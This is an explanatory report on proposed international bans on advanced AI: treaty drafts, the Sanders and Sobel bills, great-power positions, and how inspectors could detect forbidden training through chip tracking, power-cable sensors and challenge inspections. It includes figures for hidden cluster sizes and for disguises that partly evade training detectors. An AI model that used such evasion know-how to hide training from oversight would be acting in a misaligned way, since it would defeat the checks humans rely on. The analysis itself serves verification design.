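# Enforcing an international ban on advanced AI development, and the legitimacy of resisting it

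## What would an international ban on advanced AI forbid, and who wants one?

An international ban on advanced AI would be an agreement among states to prohibit AI above some level of capability, or AI built with more than some amount of computing. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists, but there are a handful of proposals: treaty drafts by researchers, a public statement with many signatories, and bills in the American and British legislatures. They differ in what they would forbid, for how long, and in how they use the term "superintelligence".

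### The technology and the vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems by having a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, process a vast quantity of text and other data. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the program's outputs. Because training consists of arithmetic, the size of a training run can be measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or six trillion trillion operations.

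A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which training a model needs approval or is illegal. Treaty drafters worry about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until the model exists. They like to use FLOP as a stand-in because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

Superintelligence, or ASI, usually means AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Trump administration officials, however, now use "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so when they speak of leading the world in superintelligence, they do not mean what campaigners want to prohibit. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

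People also confuse three policies. A ban prohibits development with no fixed end, a pause halts it until stated conditions are met, and pacing deliberately slows it without halting it. In practice, bans and pauses overlap, because several proposals called prohibitions include conditions for lifting them.

### Whom a treaty binds

A treaty binds the states that join it, but each state normally has to pass its own law to make the banned conduct a crime. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) follows this pattern. Its central article has each state party undertake to prohibit certain systems, and a later one makes each state responsible for regulating the developers under its jurisdiction. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the United Kingdom by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence,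 shows what a national law could look like. It uses the wording "A person commits an offence if they", and its offences apply to companies, engineers and the Crown.

States, companies and individuals can all resist a ban. A state can decline to join, withdraw, or join and cheat. A company can move its work abroad, hide it, or challenge the law in court. An engineer can continue her work in private or publish what she knows. Some of these acts are legal and others are not. A state that never joined breaks no treaty, since treaties do not bind states without their consent, and a company working there may break no law. But an engineer doing the same work in a neighboring country that has written the ban into its law could go to prison.

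### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Under Miotti's draft, states would forbid the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any system above a computing limit of 10^24 FLOP, called the "Moratorium Threshold". The draft would also outlaw human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing they used. Developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP could continue if they showed that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Miotti expected to lower the thresholds over time, as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. An international agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy such systems safely.

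The draft is now mainly of historical interest. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the cap. A ban on possession at that cap would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a far shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It specifies no threshold, inspectors or penalties. Its brevity probably helped it attract people who agree on little else, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan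 Rice.

The most developed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify compliance. It would not restrict current, safe applications. It would restrict what scientists may work on, by prohibiting research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without the risks they fear: human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They also concede that the political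 will for it does not yet exist.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

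Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also counts any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is broad, since "match" is a much lower bar than "greatly exceed". Axios reported that on the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level. People will probably argue over whether the permanent ban would cover a model already on the market.

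The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September, working from ControlAI's text. ControlAI defines a superintelligent system as an AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system that outperformed every chemist alive but could not threaten security in this way would fall outside it and, quite possibly, inside the American one. The British draft would also restrict precursors, meaning capabilities and inputs that could lead to superintelligence. Its purpose clause attaches no date or condition to the prohibition.

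These texts differ on who would decide when development can resume. Miotti gives the decision to an international agency, and the American bill lets a federal regulator decide when to end its temporary pause. The signatories of the 2025 statement would leave the decision to scientific opinion and the public, but they don't say who would determine what scientists and the public think.

### Prohibition, pacing and refusal

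Supporters of prohibition start from the claim that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as Sobel told Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. He likened such a system to a rogue power stationed inside Britain's own data centres. If he is right, rules about building it carefully would not help, because nobody knows what building it carefully would involve. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international one.

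Advocates of pacing accept much of the prohibitionists' diagnosis but reject a ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. It proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026): outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Amodei's second essay, in November, set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Under pacing, companies would keep building more capable systems but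 have more time to make each one safe, whereas prohibitionists want nobody to build the later systems.

They also distrust the people who would do the pacing. Sanders's office recalls that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to honour the promise. The accusation comes from a sponsor's press release, but pacing does depend on a commitment that binds companies even when keeping it hurts their business.

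The Trump administration rejects binding international limits. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI the greatest transformation since the industrial revolution and almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling. He said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain AI and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The administration thus acknowledges that AI is dangerous, but it thinks much of the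 danger comes from falling behind, so it would see a treaty that slowed everyone as giving up the lead that protects the United States.

China's leaders speak of coordination and human control. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, as quoted in *AI Bill* (2026) from Stanisland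 Magazine, a small culture site. Neither Xi nor Guo called for a prohibition on superintelligence in these statements, which are friendlier to international rules than Washington's but leave open what China would sign.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The nearest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China. Trump and Xi agreed on it at the White House in September, and the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said its purposes were to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He did not list limits on development among them. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance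 the dialogue (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

The Shenzhen meeting produced little that a ban could build on. Bessent came home with one concrete result, an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks mentions no formal session of the dialogue, and EconoTimes' summary of the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

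More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to back Sobel's bill and to pursue an international agreement through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November, but private members' bills very rarely become law without government support.

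Burnham has since moved some way toward the signatories. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point and promised to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the G20 summit of November 2027, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. He relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would suffice for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute also said it was highly uncertain about where the present course leads. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact: human control with the ability to intervene, openness about risks, independent checks on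 developers, and public benefit. These guardrails set requirements for how companies build and run AI and don't ban any class of system, although the demand for human control, taken seriously, would rule out a system that nobody could control.

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, based on Associated Press race calls, that Democrats won both chambers in the November U.S. midterm elections. The Republican majority that made the Sanders bill unlikely to pass in September therefore ends in January, but the bill still faces obstacles. It lapses with the outgoing Congress unless it passes first, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would then need support from the rest of their party, since the proposal comes from its progressive wing. They would also need either Trump's signature or two thirds of each chamber to override the veto he has promised. It is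 now much easier to arrange committee hearings on a ban than to pass one into law.

### Whether states can enforce a ban, and whether anyone should obey it

Disputes over these proposals tend to conflate whether states can enforce a ban, whether people will obey it, and whether they ought to. Enforcement depends on detection, criminal law, and pressure on governments that stay out. Obedience depends only partly on policing, since people keep many laws that no one checks and break others under heavy surveillance. Counting chips or convictions cannot settle whether people ought to obey.

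According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the central objections to sweeping restrictions is that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. If this prediction about compliance is correct, a ban by one country might achieve little, but it does not follow that an American engineer may ignore the law. Sobel's argument gives a strong reason to forbid superintelligence if nobody can control it. It does not show that inspectors could find a hidden training run, or that the governments imposing the ban have the right to bind people who had no say.

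Political philosophers mark part of this difference by distinguishing two senses of legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those governed, that they ought to obey an authority. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. A ban could have either without the other. Enforcement and legitimacy still affect each other. A ban that most developers think is rightful needs fewer inspectors, and one that rivals openly flout may have a weaker claim to the obedience of those who still comply.

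## Could inspectors detect forbidden AI training?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips come from a handful of factories and draw a lot of electricity, which gives inspectors something to look for. If a treaty sets a low limit on training, violations are harder to detect, because a run just above the limit needs far less hardware than a frontier run. MIRI's draft agreement is the easiest proposal to test because it gives numbers for nearly everything.

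### What the MIRI draft would forbid and monitor

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data to the agreement's technical body, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them, so this limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving them rather than from using them.

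The main limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they expect algorithms to improve, as Miotti does.

A limit on training would achieve little if people could train in private, so the draft also limits hardware. Anyone with computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Owners could not avoid it by splitting up their chips, because chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if a fast connection links them or if they work on the same task. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work, such as running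 existing models.

### How much hardware a forbidden run needs

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for measuring AI chips. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume that each does about 40 per cent of the maximum, or 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations per second. The length of a training run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of this rate and the number of chips.

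Sixteen chips together perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A small group with that many unmonitored chips could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where training is forbidden, would take a hundred times as long, or about five years.

In 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 chips, which would take a large industrial site. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, would need only about 290 chips in the same time.

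Lower-precision arithmetic reduces these figures. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers can do much of their training in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent use of the chip's capacity, which gives each chip almost 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years, and a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 11,700 chips. Newer chips that support 4-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these figures again, where training works at that precision.

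The draft counts low-precision operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, so developers cannot reduce their total by using lower precision. The rule preserves the training limit, but chips still run faster at lower precision, so an unmonitored cluster of permitted size would reach that limit in two years instead of five. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

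### Finding the chips

Authorities would first have to find the chips that already exist. Owners would have to report their clusters, and authorities would compare the reports with the sales records of chip makers and server companies such as Nvidia and Dell. Authorities would also interview the technicians who build data centres, look for unusual electricity use, and inspect suspicious buildings. Each country would then give the technical body a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days.

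Scher and colleagues want authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Except for the very largest clusters, these deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic. A thousand chips, for example, would take about 12 days. The aim is to find most clusters before their owners could finish a forbidden training run. But this schedule is hard to reconcile with the draft's binding text, which gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster, including the smallest. The two-year timetable looks more realistic.

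Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. They cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

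Satellites can help inspectors find large sites, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants that look out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

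At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, clusters of different sizes compare as follows:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Registration deadline (Scher and colleagues) | Detectable from outside, if nobody hides it (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Day 1 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Day 10 | With difficulty |
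| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | Day 100 | Hardly |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 2 years | Hardly |

A site with just under 10,000 chips might go undetected by satellites and still perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is 35 times the draft's limit and more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In ten months, it could reach 10^26 FLOP. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of public research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

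Other proposals in the comparison would forbid only training runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A 10^27 FLOP run lasting 100 days would need about 290,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. So a higher limit is much easier to police, but also permits more capable models.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared site. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor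 would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this scheme, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and so does smuggling.

If factory tracking worked, the search for hidden chips would get easier with time, because nobody could add to a secret stock and AI chips usually work for only a few years. The danger would be greatest early in the agreement, when hidden chips were newest and inspectors least experienced.

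If evidence pointed to a secret site, a country could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the host has not declared. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and each country would face at most 20 such visits a year. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve every visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues at MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Because either power could block inspections under the proposed agreement, both would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, as the drafters expect.

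### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. The draft would allow inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do other work), but the same chips can also be used for training. The draft provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

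In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep secure records of what they run | Some features are common already, but states could probably get around them; insecure chips may need replacing |
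| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Needs development, along with secure computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
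| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | In use already; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it gives little reason to think inspectors could detect a forbidden run on 290 chips.

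*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), discusses how soon different verification methods could be ready. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Another option is to limit the data flowing between groups of chips, since training on many chips requires far more of this traffic than inference does. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor, housed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, that would check the chip's activity against what its owner had declared. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms would need years of research.

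The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop security features built into chips that could resist a government cheating in secret, and months to develop weaker ones. Scher and colleagues, writing more than a year later, knew of no significant progress, so they kept the full estimate. Until such features exist, they would require that inspectors be permanently present or that the chips stay idle.

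Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements could reliably expose a determined cheat, though they thought the method might work if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. Several groups tested the idea in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise training from chips' own readings, such as power and temperature. Many of their examples were training runs disguised as something else. The program was about 98 per cent accurate overall but caught only 43 per cent of the training runs that used the hardest disguise to detect. The readings also pass through the operator's own software, so a cheating government could falsify them.

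In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. Training, unlike inference, repeatedly updates a model's parameters, and each update leaves a distinctive trace in the current. The researchers used this trace to tell training from inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, on models their program had not seen before. They then tried four ways of disguising training. Their improved detector caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule for detecting the update itself. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

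In November, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the chip doing permitted work and had a program flag everything else, rather than teaching it what cheating looks like, so an inspector would not have to anticipate how someone might cheat. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

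The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If it leaves out a legitimate activity, the alarm rings almost constantly and inspectors know something is wrong. But an operator who secretly trains during the recording can cause the system to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control that first recording session closely.

Both power-cable studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,300 an hour across 29,000 chips. However, a single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, and inspectors would not need to watch every chip. If a run used thousands of chips for months, inspectors would have many chances to catch it even by checking a small random sample. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre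 Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can also detect hidden training in which many chips work in step.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. It does not address undeclared chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Such checks could be tested under export controls long before any treaty exists.

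### What earlier treaties caught, and how

Comparisons with arms control are common in this field. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares tracking AI chips to the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of the ingredients for poison gas, but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. Cases in which a government broke its promises are more useful than these general comparisons because they show what revealed the violation.

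The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to found it and then expanded its own weapons programme, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

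Detection of the Soviet biological weapons programme depended on an accident and a defector. The MIRI draft tries to make defection easier by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and by cancelling any contract that forbids them to speak. People who believed that a secret project might kill everyone would have a strong motive to report it. But the Soviet programme stayed secret for well over a decade despite its size, and a 100-day training run only has to stay secret until it ends. AI inspectors do have an advantage over bioweapons inspectors, because a 10^26 run needs thousands of traceable chips and a matching power supply, while a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in an ordinary building with equipment that also makes vaccines. This advantage shrinks for smaller runs and disappears for research that needs only a few people and common computers.

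Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme while under international inspection. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked declared material in declared places and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, including in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One method used giant electromagnets. Most Western experts considered this method obsolete and were not looking for it.

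Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. Satellite pictures and information from a defector helped them find the equipment and documents within months. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors look for undeclared ones. Stronger inspections can also establish that a state has no secret programme. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they found no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme, and an American search after the 2003 invasion confirmed that it had not.

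AI inspectors could repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made in Iraq before 1991 if they monitored only declared data centres, however well. The power-cable tests of 2026 apply only to those sites. Challenge inspections could cover undeclared sites, but a great power that can veto them is in a far stronger position than Iraq was after its defeat. Forbidden training may also be harder to prove than uranium work, which leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth long afterwards. A finished training run leaves a file that fits on a few disks. Inspectors who arrived a day late would probably still find the chips, but might not be able to prove what they had been used for.

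Nuclear inspection is a more encouraging precedent for checks at declared sites. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, and states have put up with this for decades.

The last case concerns CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end its production by 2010, after which its concentration in the air should have fallen at a predictable rate. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline had slowed since about 2012, apparently because someone was making the gas again. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, chiefly the provinces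 of Shandong and Hebei. By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

Scientists could detect the violation without China's permission because the gas lasts for decades and spreads around the world, and they knew how much of it there should have been. AI training releases nothing comparable. Its waste heat fades within a short distance and looks much like the heat from any other industry.

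The nearest equivalent is counting chips. If inspectors know how many chips the factories have made and how many are at declared sites, they can calculate how many are unaccounted for, much as scientists inferred from surplus gas in the air that someone was producing it. On Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, the difference today would be about a million chips. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, a million chips could complete a 10^26 run in about three days if someone gathered them in one place. They are more likely scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, but inspectors could not tell which is true from the count alone. They also could not tell where the chips are, whereas the atmospheric scientists could use the wind to locate the source of the gas.

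## Would limits on chips and training hold over time?

A treaty that worked at first could weaken in two ways. First, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, expect models trained at their limit of 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. Second, chips can be secretly taken out of monitored sites, or never enter them.

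### How fast the computing requirement falls

Researchers call the first trend algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. They usually express it as the factor by which the computing needed for a given level of performance falls each year.

The standard historical estimate is that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, falling by roughly two-thirds each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on two tests of text prediction. The halving time could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

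Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and many more tests. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then separated the effect of computing from the effect of better methods with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, k is how much capability rises with extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

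That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures for how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The median line implied a sixteenfold fall each year, and an average weighted across capability levels implied a sixtyfold fall. The author forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor would lie between 2 and 200.

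Lines like these often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computing. Taken as a monthly rate, that would mean the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of more than 200 million a year. The article's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) supports a slower rate. It reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that the part due to better algorithms is close to the rate in the 2024 paper once cheaper hardware is taken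 out.

The catch-up rate matters most for judging whether someone could rebuild one of today's leading models under the limit. The slower estimates are probably the better guide to whether someone could build a model better than any that exists, since nobody can copy such a model.

### How long a fixed limit would last

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold drop to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 takes log(100)/log(r) years. A drop to 10^22, where the draft's monitoring begins, takes twice as long.

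| Yearly reduction | Source of the estimate | Years to reach 10^24 FLOP | Years to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
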